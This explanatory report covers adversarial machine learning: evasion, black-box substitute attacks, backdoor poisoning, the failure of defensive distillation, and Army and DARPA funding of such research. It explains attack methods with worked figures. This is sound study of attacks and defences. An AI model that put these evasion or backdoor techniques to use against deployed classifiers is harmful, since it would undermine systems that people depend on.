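# Military involvement in research on attacking and defending machine learning classifiers, as shown in open publications

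## How classifiers are attacked, and how a paper shows military involvement

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and defences against them. Its best-known finding is that a slight, well-chosen change to a picture can make a computer misidentify what it shows, while a human viewer notices nothing wrong. Universities and technology companies do much of the research. Armed forces also employ some of the researchers and pay for the work of others, because their own image-analysis systems may be vulnerable to such attacks, and so may an enemy's. Some of this military work appears in ordinary scientific publications, where anyone can see who wrote it and who paid for it. Understanding these publications requires knowing how the attacks work and how much a paper's author affiliations and funding statements can prove about military involvement.

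### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a set of classes. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a malware detector, which labels a program file benign or malicious. An image classifier takes a picture as a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and combines them with other numbers, called weights, to compute a score for each class. It outputs the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on a large collection of images with known labels. An object detector is a more complex model that finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each and names its class.

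An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The usual formal definition asks for the smallest alteration that works. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write it in this form:

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

Here x is the original image as a list of numbers, k(x) is the class the model assigns to it, and r is the list of changes, one for each number. The length of r, written ‖r‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The larger Δ(x) is, the harder it is to change the model's output for that image. The formula does not include what the image actually shows. The claim that a person would still see the original object is an assumption that depends on r being small.

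For a linear classifier the problem has an exact solution. Such a model computes a single score, f(x) = w·x + b, which means that it multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds the results and adds a constant b. A positive score gives one class and a negative score the other. The smallest change that brings the score to zero is

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

An imaginary image has two pixels, with brightness 0.6 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier with weights 3 and −4 and constant 0.7 labels it "tank" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. The score is 3 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.5, so the output is "tank". Since ‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25, the formula gives r = −(0.5/25) × (3, −4) = (−0.06, 0.08). Adding r changes the pixels to 0.54 and 0.58 and the score to exactly zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen r by 2 per cent to cross the boundary, which makes the score −0.01 and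 the output "truck". Any change shorter than 0.1, the length of r, would not have changed the label.

With two pixels, the changes are large enough to see. Real images have many thousands of pixels, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why this helps the attacker. If the attacker shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixels. With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.004, about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file, two pixels move the score by 0.0004 and ten thousand pixels move it by 2. Random noise of the same strength moves the score very little because its effects mostly cancel out.

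Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. They set ε to 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, which makes the change visible. They defend this choice by arguing that each pixel in these images is essentially ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

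A deep neural network stacks many layers of such sums with a nonlinear step between them, and no formula gives its smallest adversarial change. Attackers approximate it by computing a gradient, which shows how much a tiny increase in each pixel would raise or lower the model's error. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel once, by ε, in the direction that raises the error. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear near the image, applies the exact solution above, and repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes. It may not find the smallest change, but it gets much closer than the fast gradient sign method. On GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, DeepFool's average change was about 0.2 per cent of the image's length, while the fast gradient sign method needed 4.7 per cent to fool the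 network on nine images in ten.

The cause of this weakness is less settled than its existence. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their crude one-step method as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly, so that small changes add up in them as they do in the 3-and-7 classifier. Another explanation is that models learn patterns that predict the label well but that human vision does not use.

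### Kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a vocabulary for the field. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker intervenes, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can control.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters only the input to a model that has already been trained, as in the tank example. A poisoning attack corrupts the data from which the model learns, most simply by adding training images with false labels. Developers usually notice poisoning meant to ruin the model altogether, because accuracy drops in routine tests. Poisoning that targets a few chosen inputs is much harder to spot.

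A backdoor, or trojan, makes a classifier give a label of the attacker's choice to any image that contains a trigger. In 2017 a group of researchers pasted a small patch onto some of a classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. It handled images without the patch normally, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. Later researchers planted backdoors in face recognition systems, using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. A backdoor of this kind demands more of the attacker than evasion does, because someone must tamper with the training data and later put the trigger in front of the camera. A supplier who trains the model for a customer is well placed to tamper with the data.

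Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. Few real attackers know this much, and Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study this setting is to test defences against the worst case. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, but can find adversarial examples by submitting many slightly different images and observing the results. Recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. The attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the real target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image that fools one model also fools another that does the same task. Transfer is probably the most important property for military purposes, because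 an army can seldom send test images to an enemy's targeting system.

An attacker can do all of this on a computer by editing an image file. A physical attack changes the object itself. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers. The pattern has to work despite the limits of the camera and changes in distance, angle and light, so attackers often compute it over many simulated views. Object detectors are harder still to attack, because the attacker must fool the model in many candidate boxes of different sizes. A success rate on image files is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work on vehicles in a field.

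Research and practice also differ in how attackers make adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (web pages that imitate real ones to steal passwords). The investigators identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The criminals behind them had cropped, masked or blurred images, without computing any gradients.

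No existing defence fully solves the problem. The most common is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut a network's error rate on such examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on normal images somewhat and requires a good deal of extra computing. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that no small change to a given image will alter the output, has so far required too much computing for large networks. Many other proposed defences failed soon after publication. One team got past 13 of them by tailoring its attack to each.

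### Why armed forces care

Armies use classifiers and object detectors to sort through more imagery than their analysts could watch. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), an article for a NATO centre on air power, describes operations in Iraq and Syria in which computer vision software detected people and objects of interest. Such imagery can include infrared and radar pictures, which the NIST taxonomy also counts as images. Researchers can attack models for these with the same mathematics they use against models for ordinary photographs.

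Alhajjar, a mathematician at the US Military Academy at West Point, says an autonomous weapon might mistake friendly combat vehicles for enemy ones, or a recognition system might label an explosive device as a rock and an enemy fighter jet as a bird. These examples are hypothetical, and he cites no battlefield case. He argues more convincingly that military systems face an opponent with the time, energy and skill to compute an adversarial pattern, whereas few people in civilian life have both the motive and the means. Commanders also most want to send machines where the risk to soldiers is greatest, which tends to be ground the enemy controls, where the enemy can arrange what the cameras see.

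Alhajjar writes about defence, but an army can use the same calculation to keep enemy drones from recognising its vehicles. Military action to make an opponent's AI systems fail is called counter-AI. Researchers usually have to build an attack to test a defence, so you can seldom tell from the mathematics in a paper which of the two its sponsor had in mind.

### Signs of military involvement in a paper

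Readers can tell little about military involvement from a paper's technical content, so they have to look at the parts most people skip. The 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues, an early experiment in black-box attack, is a good example because it contains many signs of military involvement.

The most direct evidence of military involvement is an author's employer. The Papernot paper has six authors. Three list Pennsylvania State University, one the University of Wisconsin and one OpenAI, while the sixth, Ananthram Swami, lists the US Army Research Laboratory. A defence affiliation proves that a military employee contributed to the work, or at least put his name to it. It does not show how much he did or whether a superior asked for it. Military employers also differ. Alhajjar teaches mathematics to cadets and does research at the Army Cyber Institute, and a professor's article is poor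 evidence of a weapons project. Affiliations can also be out of date. A footnote to the Papernot paper records that one author did the work while at Google, which is not among the printed affiliations.

An e-mail address can confirm an author's employer. Swami's address ends in "mail.mil", a US military domain, and the "civ" before the @ sign marks a civilian employee. Such an address proves that its holder had an account on a military system, which contractors can also have. An author without one may still work for the military, since West Point's domain is westpoint.edu, which looks like that of any American college.

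Funding acknowledgments give more detail. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge support from the Army Research Laboratory under Cooperative Agreement W911NF-13-2-0045 and from the Army Research Office under grant W911NF-13-1-0421. Readers can decode these numbers using the Defense Department's numbering rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The first six characters identify the office that made the award, and the next two digits give the fiscal year in which it assigned the number, here 2013. The ninth character shows the kind of award: 1 for a grant, 2 for a cooperative agreement, and 3 for most other forms of support outside ordinary purchasing.

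The acknowledgement proves that army money supported the research. Both award numbers in it date from 2013, about three years before the paper, so the army probably did not have this particular experiment in mind when it signed. The acknowledgement does not include the army's share of the cost, and the army was not the only sponsor, since Papernot also held a Google fellowship.

Contractors are required to make this kind of disclosure. The clause *Acknowledgment of Support and Disclaimer* (1995) in the DFARS, the US Defense Department's purchasing rules, obliges them to name the agency and the contract number in any publication that comes out of the contract. Outside scientific journals, they must add that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the agency's views. The Papernot paper has a similar sentence, but this wording is standard and doesn't show that the research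 was independent or that anyone had something to hide. In August 2025 the Department of Defense, in *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), proposed that contractors also state how much money they received, unless the programme manager waives the requirement. The clause still had its 1995 date in the DFARS edition of 7 May 2026, so the change had not been incorporated by then.

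A notice about government rights often appears at the bottom of the first page. In this case the publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, acknowledges that "an employee, contractor or affiliate of the United States government" wrote or co-wrote the article, and that the government therefore keeps a free, non-exclusive right to publish or reproduce it. The notice shows a link to the government but not necessarily to the military, because an article by a scientist at a civilian agency would carry the same wording. The right applies to the text of the article and gives the army no special claim on the method, which any reader is free to try.

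The venue is weaker evidence of military involvement. Papernot and colleagues presented their paper at an academic security conference in Abu Dhabi that had no apparent link to an army. Alhajjar's article appeared with a NATO centre under the subtitle "A Threat to NATO Missions". A military venue shows who the intended readers were, but civilians can write for those readers too, and defence scientists often publish in civilian venues.

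The last sign of military involvement is the use that authors state for their work. The opening examples in Papernot and colleagues' paper include malware that passes for legitimate software and a stop sign that a car reads as a yield sign, but no weapons. A paper about tanks or aerial photographs is more suggestive, but authors state a use mainly to persuade readers and reviewers that a problem matters. A student with no military connection can choose tanks because a public set of tank pictures exists, while an army with a real application in mind has good reason to let its scientists write about road signs.

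### Employing, paying, directing and using

An armed force may employ one of a paper's authors, pay for the work, direct it, or use the result. Reports about "military AI research" tend to conflate these four relations, but each can hold without the others, and the signs above are much stronger evidence for some than for others.

Employment and payment are the easiest kinds of military involvement to identify. If reported correctly, an affiliation establishes employment and an acknowledgement establishes payment, but neither implies the other. Alhajjar's biography names the army's academy as his employer and lists grants from two civilian science agencies, as well as the National Security Agency and the Army Research Laboratory, without tying any of them to the article. At Penn State, the university employed the researchers and the army helped pay for the work. Counting papers by affiliation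 alone misses cases like this, where the military appears only as a sponsor.

Direction means that the military chose the question, took part in decisions along the way or could stop the work. Papers seldom discuss it, so the type of award is the best clue. Under the federal regulations, a grant supports a public purpose, and the Defense Department does not expect to be substantially involved in the research. A cooperative agreement is similar, but the department does expect substantial involvement. Under a procurement contract, the government buys goods or services for its own direct benefit or use. The military's influence over the work therefore tends to grow from grant to cooperative agreement to contract, though even with a grant the sponsor decides which proposal to fund. The digit 2 in the Army Research Laboratory's award number for the Papernot project marks a cooperative agreement,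 and a laboratory scientist is a coauthor. Together these suggest that the army took some part in the research, but they do not show that it picked the topic or approved the experiments.

These categories are American. A paper from Seoul or The Hague has no award number that a reader can decode with US regulations, so the reader has to judge military involvement mostly from the employer and the wording of the funding note.

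People most want to know whether an armed force uses a method, but a paper can hardly ever establish this. A right to reprint an article does not show whether anyone has built the method into a system. An army can also use a method without having employed or paid its inventor. Three Google employees devised the fast gradient sign method, and within two years Papernot and colleagues, with army money and an army co-author, were using it in their own experiments, though this was still research. Showing that an armed force has put such a method into service takes evidence from outside the paper, such as a purchase record, an official programme description or a piece of equipment that someone has examined.

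## The US Army Research Laboratory and the early attack papers

Ananthram Swami, the Army Research Laboratory scientist who helped write the black-box paper, also co-wrote two other early papers on fooling deep networks, one presenting a white-box attack and the other a defence. He worked mainly with Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University on all three papers. The experiments are about ten years old and mostly concern small networks that read handwritten digits, so their success rates are a poor guide to current classifiers. The papers matter here because they show what kind of research the Army paid for, and because other researchers tested the results and overturned some of them.

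### An attack that changes few pixels

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) built an attack that changes a few pixels a lot, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel a little. They thought this would suit inputs such as program files, which are harder to alter than pictures. The attacker also chooses in advance which wrong answer the network should give, such as reading a particular 0 as a 7.

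In this white-box attack, the attacker uses the network's weights to compute how much each class's score would change if a given pixel became brighter. A useful pixel raises the score of the target class and lowers the scores of the others. Few single pixels do both, so the algorithm searches through pairs. For each pair, it computes α, the total effect on the target class's score, and β, the total effect on the scores of all other classes. It keeps only pairs with α above zero and β below zero, and picks the one with the largest −α × β.

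Papernot and colleagues give an example with two pixels. The first has an effect of 5 on the target class and 0.1 on the other classes, and fails because it also raises the others. The second has an effect of −0.5 on the target and −6 on the others, and fails because it lowers the target. Together they raise the target (α = 4.5) and lower the others (β = −5.9), so the pair passes, with a value of 26.55. The algorithm sets the chosen pair to full brightness, recomputes everything and repeats until the label changes or it has altered 14.5 per cent of the image.

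The researchers tested the attack on 30,000 images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and tried to make the classifier mistake each image for each of the nine wrong digits. Of the 270,000 attempts, 97.10 per cent succeeded. The successful ones changed an average of 4.02 per cent of the input, or about 32 of an image's 784 pixels, and each took less than a second to compute.

Thirty-two pixels at full brightness are visible as speckles, so the researchers tested whether people could still read the digits. Participants recruited online named 95.3 per cent of the unaltered digits correctly. They named about 90 per cent correctly when the attack had changed up to 14.29 per cent of the pixels, and 71 per cent when it had changed more.

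The method did not scale well to larger images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried it at the University of California, Berkeley, on a classifier for colour photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. Comparing all pairs of pixels would have taken about 2³⁶ (nearly 70 billion) operations at every step, and without comparing pairs, the method's success rate fell sharply, so they recorded it as a failure on photographs. It worked on digits, but it had to change at least 45 pixels on average, while their own attack changed 16. Aerial images are often larger than these photographs, so the 97 per cent figure was not good evidence of a threat to military image analysis.

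### A substitute trained on the target's answers

The attack in the black-box paper does not require knowing the target's weights. The attacker gathers a few images of the kind the target classifies, sends them to the target and records the labels it returns. He then trains his own network, the substitute, on them. The substitute is a poor copy at first, and he needs more images to improve it. Papernot and colleagues tried adding random noise to the images they had, but the substitutes did not learn from the resulting labels.

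Their solution was to let the substitute guide the questions. For each image x, the attacker makes a new one:

x′ = x + λ × sign(J)

J measures how the substitute's score for the image's label changes with each pixel, and λ is the size of the step, here a tenth of the brightness range. Each new image is therefore shifted in a direction in which the substitute's output changes fastest. The attacker sends the new images to the target, adds them to his collection with the target's answers, and trains the substitute again. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. He then runs the fast gradient sign method on the substitute and relies on the resulting images to fool the target too.

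The first target was MetaMind, a company whose online service trained classifiers for its users. The researchers uploaded 50,000 digit images and, 36 hours later, got access to a network that labelled about 95 per cent of digits correctly but whose inner workings they could not see. Their substitute, which started from 150 images, was only 81.20 per cent accurate, yet the MetaMind network misclassified 84.24 per cent of the adversarial examples made with it. They then started again from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop's trackpad. This substitute was only 67 per cent accurate, but 78.72 per cent of its adversarial examples still worked, so an attacker evidently doesn't need a very accurate copy.

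Against Amazon and Google, the researchers used a simpler substitute, a linear classifier called logistic regression. After 800 queries, the Amazon model misclassified 96.19 per cent of the adversarial examples and the Google model 88.94 per cent. According to Amazon's documentation, its service also used logistic regression, and this match probably made the attack easier. The researchers could not find out what Google used.

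These figures measure success against digit classifiers that the researchers had ordered through Google's and Amazon's services, not against the companies' own products. The attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range, more than in the 3-and-7 experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, where the change was already visible. At the same strength, between 64 and 69 per cent of adversarial examples transferred to a road-sign classifier that the researchers had trained themselves.

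Papernot and colleagues disclosed the attacks to MetaMind, Amazon and Google. In their two-sentence note on the disclosure, they say they caused no damage, since the models belonged to their own account, but they give no date and no reply from the companies. In computer security, people who find a flaw customarily warn the maker. The companies could do less with this warning than with a report of an ordinary software bug, because nobody had a fully effective defence.

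The paper also describes its attacker as having no knowledge of the model. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) object that such an attacker still knows what task the classifier performs, roughly what data it learned from and, with images, that the inputs are pixels. This objection weakens the claim of no knowledge more than it weakens the military threat, since an army could also guess that an enemy drone is looking for vehicles. Getting the 800 answers would be harder, unless the army had captured the drone or could buy the same software.

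### Defensive distillation and how it failed

Swami's third paper with the Penn State group concerns protection. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way of training a network that would make it hard to attack. It depends on the last step of a classifier, which turns the raw class scores z into probabilities p:

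pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, on those probabilities instead of the plain labels, and sets the temperature back to 1 before using it.

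The paper argues that the probabilities contain more information than the labels, for instance that a certain 7 looks a little like a 1, and that a network trained on them would react more smoothly to small changes in its input. In tests, the success rate of the few-pixel attack fell from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on digits, and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on small colour photographs. The gradients that attackers rely on shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

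They acknowledged that they had tested only one attack and that others might still work. They also argued, too confidently, that the defence would not start an arms race, since even an attacker who knew about it would have no clear way to adapt.

Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They reduced the classifier's raw scores before its last step and made two other minor changes. The modified attack fooled a distilled digit classifier on 96.4 per cent of images, changing 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. In their longer paper the following month, three new attacks succeeded on every image, with or without distillation.

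Carlini and Wagner also worked out why the defence had looked so effective. A network trained at temperature 100 learns to make its raw scores about 100 times larger to offset the division by T. The defender then sets the temperature back to 1, which removes the division but leaves the scores large. If an ordinary network gives two classes scores of 10 and 5, the second class has a probability of about 0.7 per cent. With scores of 1,000 and 500, its probability is around 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so the attack algorithm has no direction to follow and stops.

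Distillation leaves adversarial examples almost as close to the original image as before. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation at temperature 100 increased the average size of the raw scores from 5.8 to 482, but higher temperatures did not change how far their attack had to move an image. Researchers call this kind of false protection gradient masking.

The black-box attack also gets around defensive distillation. The attacker's substitute model has not been distilled, so its gradients are intact, and in tests by Papernot and colleagues the resulting adversarial examples fooled the distilled target at every temperature they tried. Swami co-authored both the defence and this attack on it.

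Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence did stop the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, when the attacker applied it directly to the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner found the same, even after correcting for the temperature, and could not explain why. But *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that a targeted version of the method also gets past distillation. If so, the original tests missed a weakness that a simple attack could exploit.

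In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defence. They proposed a new version that lets the network assign suspicious inputs to an extra "outlier" class. It labelled 97.28 per cent of normal digits correctly, against 98.41 per cent for an undefended network, and resisted many small changes, though one attack could still succeed at certain settings. They called their evaluation preliminary. An army that had adopted the 2015 defence because of the 0.45 per cent figure would have been protected against the attacks published by then, but not against an opponent who adjusted one of them.

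### What the acknowledgements show about the Army's part

Comparison with the related papers makes the signs of military involvement in the black-box paper more informative. Swami's mail.mil address appears in all three of his papers in the series, so his connection with the laboratory lasted throughout. He is also the last author each time, but the papers do not list who did what. Some research groups put the senior scientist last, and others put the person who did least there.

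The publisher's notice about government rights in the black-box paper refers to an author's link with the government. The paper's acknowledgements also authorise the government to reproduce and distribute reprints. Both 2015 papers include the same statement next to the sponsor's name, so it seems to be tied to the funding rather than to Swami's job. It isn't a reliable sign of that funding, however, because the 2017 paper by Papernot and McDaniel acknowledges the same cooperative agreement and Army Research Office grant as the black-box paper but has neither the reprint statement nor the disclaimer about official policies.

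The papers differ in their wording about the cooperative agreement. The two 2015 papers describe the research as "sponsored by the Army Research Laboratory" and name no other funder. The later black-box paper says the laboratory supported the research "in part", alongside the Army Research Office and Google. The 2015 papers are therefore stronger evidence of Army sponsorship, although the black-box paper contains more signs of it.

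The disclaimer is the weakest sign of military involvement. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) has a very similar sentence, though its main sponsor was the regional government of Sardinia.

The work that broke defensive distillation also had military funding. In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge support from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research under award FA9550-12-1-0040, as well as from Intel, Qualcomm, Cisco and the Hewlett Foundation. Under the Defense Department's numbering rules, the award is a grant and its number dates from fiscal year 2012, well before anyone had proposed the defence, so the Air Force can hardly have ordered an attack on an Army project. Carlini and Wagner also thank Papernot for discussing their version of his method with them. This looks like normal academic criticism in which both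 sides happened to have military sponsors.

Each acknowledgement of the cooperative agreement includes the words "ARL Cyber Security CRA". This is the Cyber Security Collaborative Research Alliance, a consortium of Army laboratories, universities and companies that the Army selected by competition. The alliance still exists, and Forecast International's *U.S. Army Cyber Science Looks to the Edges of Machine Learning*, an article by a defence-industry analyst, reports its funding from the Army's June 2025 budget request as $5.459 million for fiscal year 2024, $5.525 million for 2025 and a requested $5.463 million for 2026.

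All of the 2026 money is meant for a project called Adversarial-resilient Cyber Effects for Decision Dominance. Its plans include research on manipulating machine learning algorithms and on intrusion detectors that can handle new kinds of network attack without constant retraining. The plans do not include image recognition. The money comes from budget activity 1, the Defense Department's category for basic research, but Forecast International describes such alliances as a way of moving technology from the laboratory to the soldier. The budget shows that the Army has kept paying for this type of research for more than a decade, but not that any of the methods from 2015 and 2016 reached a soldier.

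### How much of the field the Army shaped

The field is older than the three well-known papers with an Army author, which suggests that the Army did not create it. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when researchers showed that spammers could get past a linear filter by disguising a few suspicious words or adding a few innocent ones. Gradient-based attacks are also older than the Army papers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues first published theirs in 2013, four years before they posted it online, and it worked on neural networks as well as on simpler classifiers.

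Their main test was a detector of malicious PDF files. Removing anything from such a file tends to break it, so their attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to get past a linear classifier. The neural networks were harder to evade at first, because their gradients were close to zero over large regions and the search stalled. The researchers then changed the attack so that it also made the files more like harmless PDFs, and it succeeded against the networks much more often. This result, published two years before defensive distillation, showed that vanishing gradients don't necessarily make a model safe.

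The same paper contains the central idea of the black-box attack. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute model on 100 files labelled by the target classifier. Attacks built using the substitute fooled the target almost as often as attacks built with full knowledge of it. The researchers worked at universities in Cagliari, Potsdam and Tübingen. They acknowledged funding from Sardinia and from Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, and named no military sponsor.

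Biggio and Roli say that the later substitute attacks essentially reuse this idea. They are defending their own priority, but the 2013 paper supports them, since it explicitly describes querying the target for labels. Papernot and colleagues cite that paper and describe it as depending on a training set collected independently. Biggio's attacker needed samples from the same kind of source as the target's training data and knew what type of classifier he faced, whereas Papernot's could start from a hundred hand-drawn digits, generate the rest, and attack a service without knowing how it worked. This was a real advance, though a smaller one than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they describe their attack as the first practical demonstration.

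The discovery that made the field famous came from researchers at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely perceptible change could make a deep network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool another network trained on different data. The black-box attack depends on this second finding.

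One of them, Ian Goodfellow, connects this work with the Army papers. The distillation paper acknowledges his comments, and he co-wrote the black-box paper. He was at Montreal in 2013, at Google when he and two colleagues devised the fast gradient sign method, and at OpenAI when the black-box paper appeared. That paper used his method to make its adversarial examples against all three companies. Technology companies therefore contributed at least as visibly to the black-box paper as the Army did, through an author, the main attack algorithm and a fellowship for Papernot.

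The Army deserves the most credit for the particular work it sponsored: the few-pixel attack, the method of generating queries, and a defence whose failure taught researchers to test against attackers who adapt. The field as a whole probably would not have looked very different without this money. According to Biggio and Roli, the Cagliari group and the Google group found gradient attacks independently, the first to test security software and the second to understand what deep networks learn. Because two groups reached the same result at about the same time, others would probably have built on it soon even without an Army sponsor.

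## GARD and SABER: DARPA's open programme and its secret one

The acknowledgements in the early attack papers show that the Army paid for research, but reveal little about what it wanted or what it would let researchers publish. There is better evidence for the programmes of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon agency that funds research by companies and universities. DARPA invites proposals in public documents called solicitations, which state its aims, who may take part and whether they may publish. In 2019 it solicited proposals for defending machine learning models against adversarial attacks, and ran the programme largely in the open. In 2025 it solicited proposals for a programme, classified Secret, to attack military systems that contain such models.

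### Defences and a shared test

DARPA solicited proposals for its open programme, GARD, in *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), which described an arms race that attackers seemed to be winning. Researchers kept building defences against particular attacks, and others kept getting past them, as Carlini and Wagner had with defensive distillation. DARPA wanted defences that would hold against whole classes of attack, and refused to fund projects aimed at only one.

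GARD divided the work between several teams that would develop defences and a separate team that would build a shared testbed. Some of the defence teams would study why models are vulnerable, and others would write practical algorithms. Government evaluators could use the testbed to run every defence against the same attacks. No organisation could hold awards for both defences and the testbed, so no team would evaluate its own defences, whereas the inventors of defensive distillation had tested it themselves.

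DARPA planned 48 months of work in three phases. In the first 12 months, teams would protect models that used one sensor, such as a single camera. The next 18 months would add several sensors of the same kind, combinations of attacks, and backdoors, which an intelligence agency was also studying through public tests in its TrojAI programme. In the last 18 months, teams would combine different kinds of sensor, such as cameras and microphones, and build defences that adapt to the attack. Every team with a practical defence had to protect models for still images and for sound, video or both. Each phase would include at least one test in the physical world, because DARPA recognised that most earlier research had altered only image files.

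The agency also fixed in advance how it would score a defence. The main score is the share of lost accuracy that the defence restores:

score = (M − P) / (N − P)

N is the model's normal accuracy, P its accuracy under attack with no defence, and M its accuracy under the same attack with the new defence. Suppose an attack cuts a classifier's accuracy from 90 to 10 per cent and a defence raises it to 66 per cent. The score is (66 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.7. Another score divides the new defence's improvement by that of an existing defence. If the existing defence raises accuracy to 38 per cent, an improvement of 28 points, the new one scores 56/28, or 2.

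For images, DARPA wanted these scores to exceed 0.3 and 1.3 in phase one, 0.7 and 2 in phase two, and 0.95 and 3 in phase three. To meet the phase three targets, the classifier in the example would have to recover to more than 86 per cent. For sound and video, the final target for the comparison with existing defences was 100. A perfect defence can reach 100 only if the existing one restores no more than a hundredth of the lost accuracy, so DARPA apparently considered the existing defences for sound and video almost useless.

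### Published attacks and publishable results

GARD's teams could use only published attacks. DARPA put developing new ones out of scope, and the government would renegotiate the work if there were not enough in the literature. The limit was looser than it sounds, because DARPA expected the testbed team to adapt published attacks to new conditions, such as a physical setting, and adapting an attack can take real invention.

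DARPA also excluded military datasets and attacks on military and other government systems. It called GARD a basic research programme and planned test scenarios that would not imitate any particular military system. A paper from GARD could therefore look much like a civilian paper on the same subject, apart from its funding note.

This openness rested on the Defense Department's policy of leaving the publication of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. In the solicitation, DARPA quoted National Security Decision Directive 189, a presidential directive of 1985, which defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The directive distinguishes it from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results companies or governments ordinarily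 restrict.

The definition of fundamental research depends on what normally happens to the results, and hardly at all on the subject, so an experiment on fooling image classifiers can count as fundamental under one award and restricted under another. Applicants to GARD had to state which they thought their work was, but the government kept sole discretion over the type of award and negotiated its terms.

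DARPA expected to place no limits on publishing fundamental research under GARD. It could accept a proposal that did not qualify as fundamental if the applicant agreed to restrictions. It would also insist on approving publications if the work was likely to reveal manufacturing technologies "unique and critical to defense" or how military systems perform. A university working under a restricted contractor could still do fundamental research if the contractor explained why the university's work qualified.

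DARPA required the defence teams to deliver papers as well as their source code. In phase two, it wanted at least two of the theory papers to offer general results to other researchers.

People and organisations outside the United States could take part if they complied with export controls, security rules and any necessary non-disclosure agreements. Tel Aviv University's research office posted the solicitation on its website, although this does not show that any Israeli team applied.

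### Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

In December 2021 DARPA announced that GARD's main tools were available to the public. Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, Google, the University of Chicago and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had produced them together (DARPA, 2021). The central tool was Armory, the software testbed. Researchers can use it to run a defence against known attacks in a chosen scenario, change the scenario, and get results that others can reproduce.

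Armory relies heavily on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of ready-made code for attacking and defending models. ART is older than GARD. VentureBeat's *When is ART useful* reports that IBM began it in 2018 and in 2020 gave it to the Linux Foundation, which looks after open-source software, but kept developing it as part of GARD. The Linux Foundation's project page, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, lists 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules.

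GARD therefore helped to maintain a free collection of attacks, although it barred its own teams from inventing them. The two policies are consistent because GARD's attacks came from published research, but working code is easier to use than a description in a paper. The toolbox also covers methods of copying a model or extracting information about its training data, which GARD left out.

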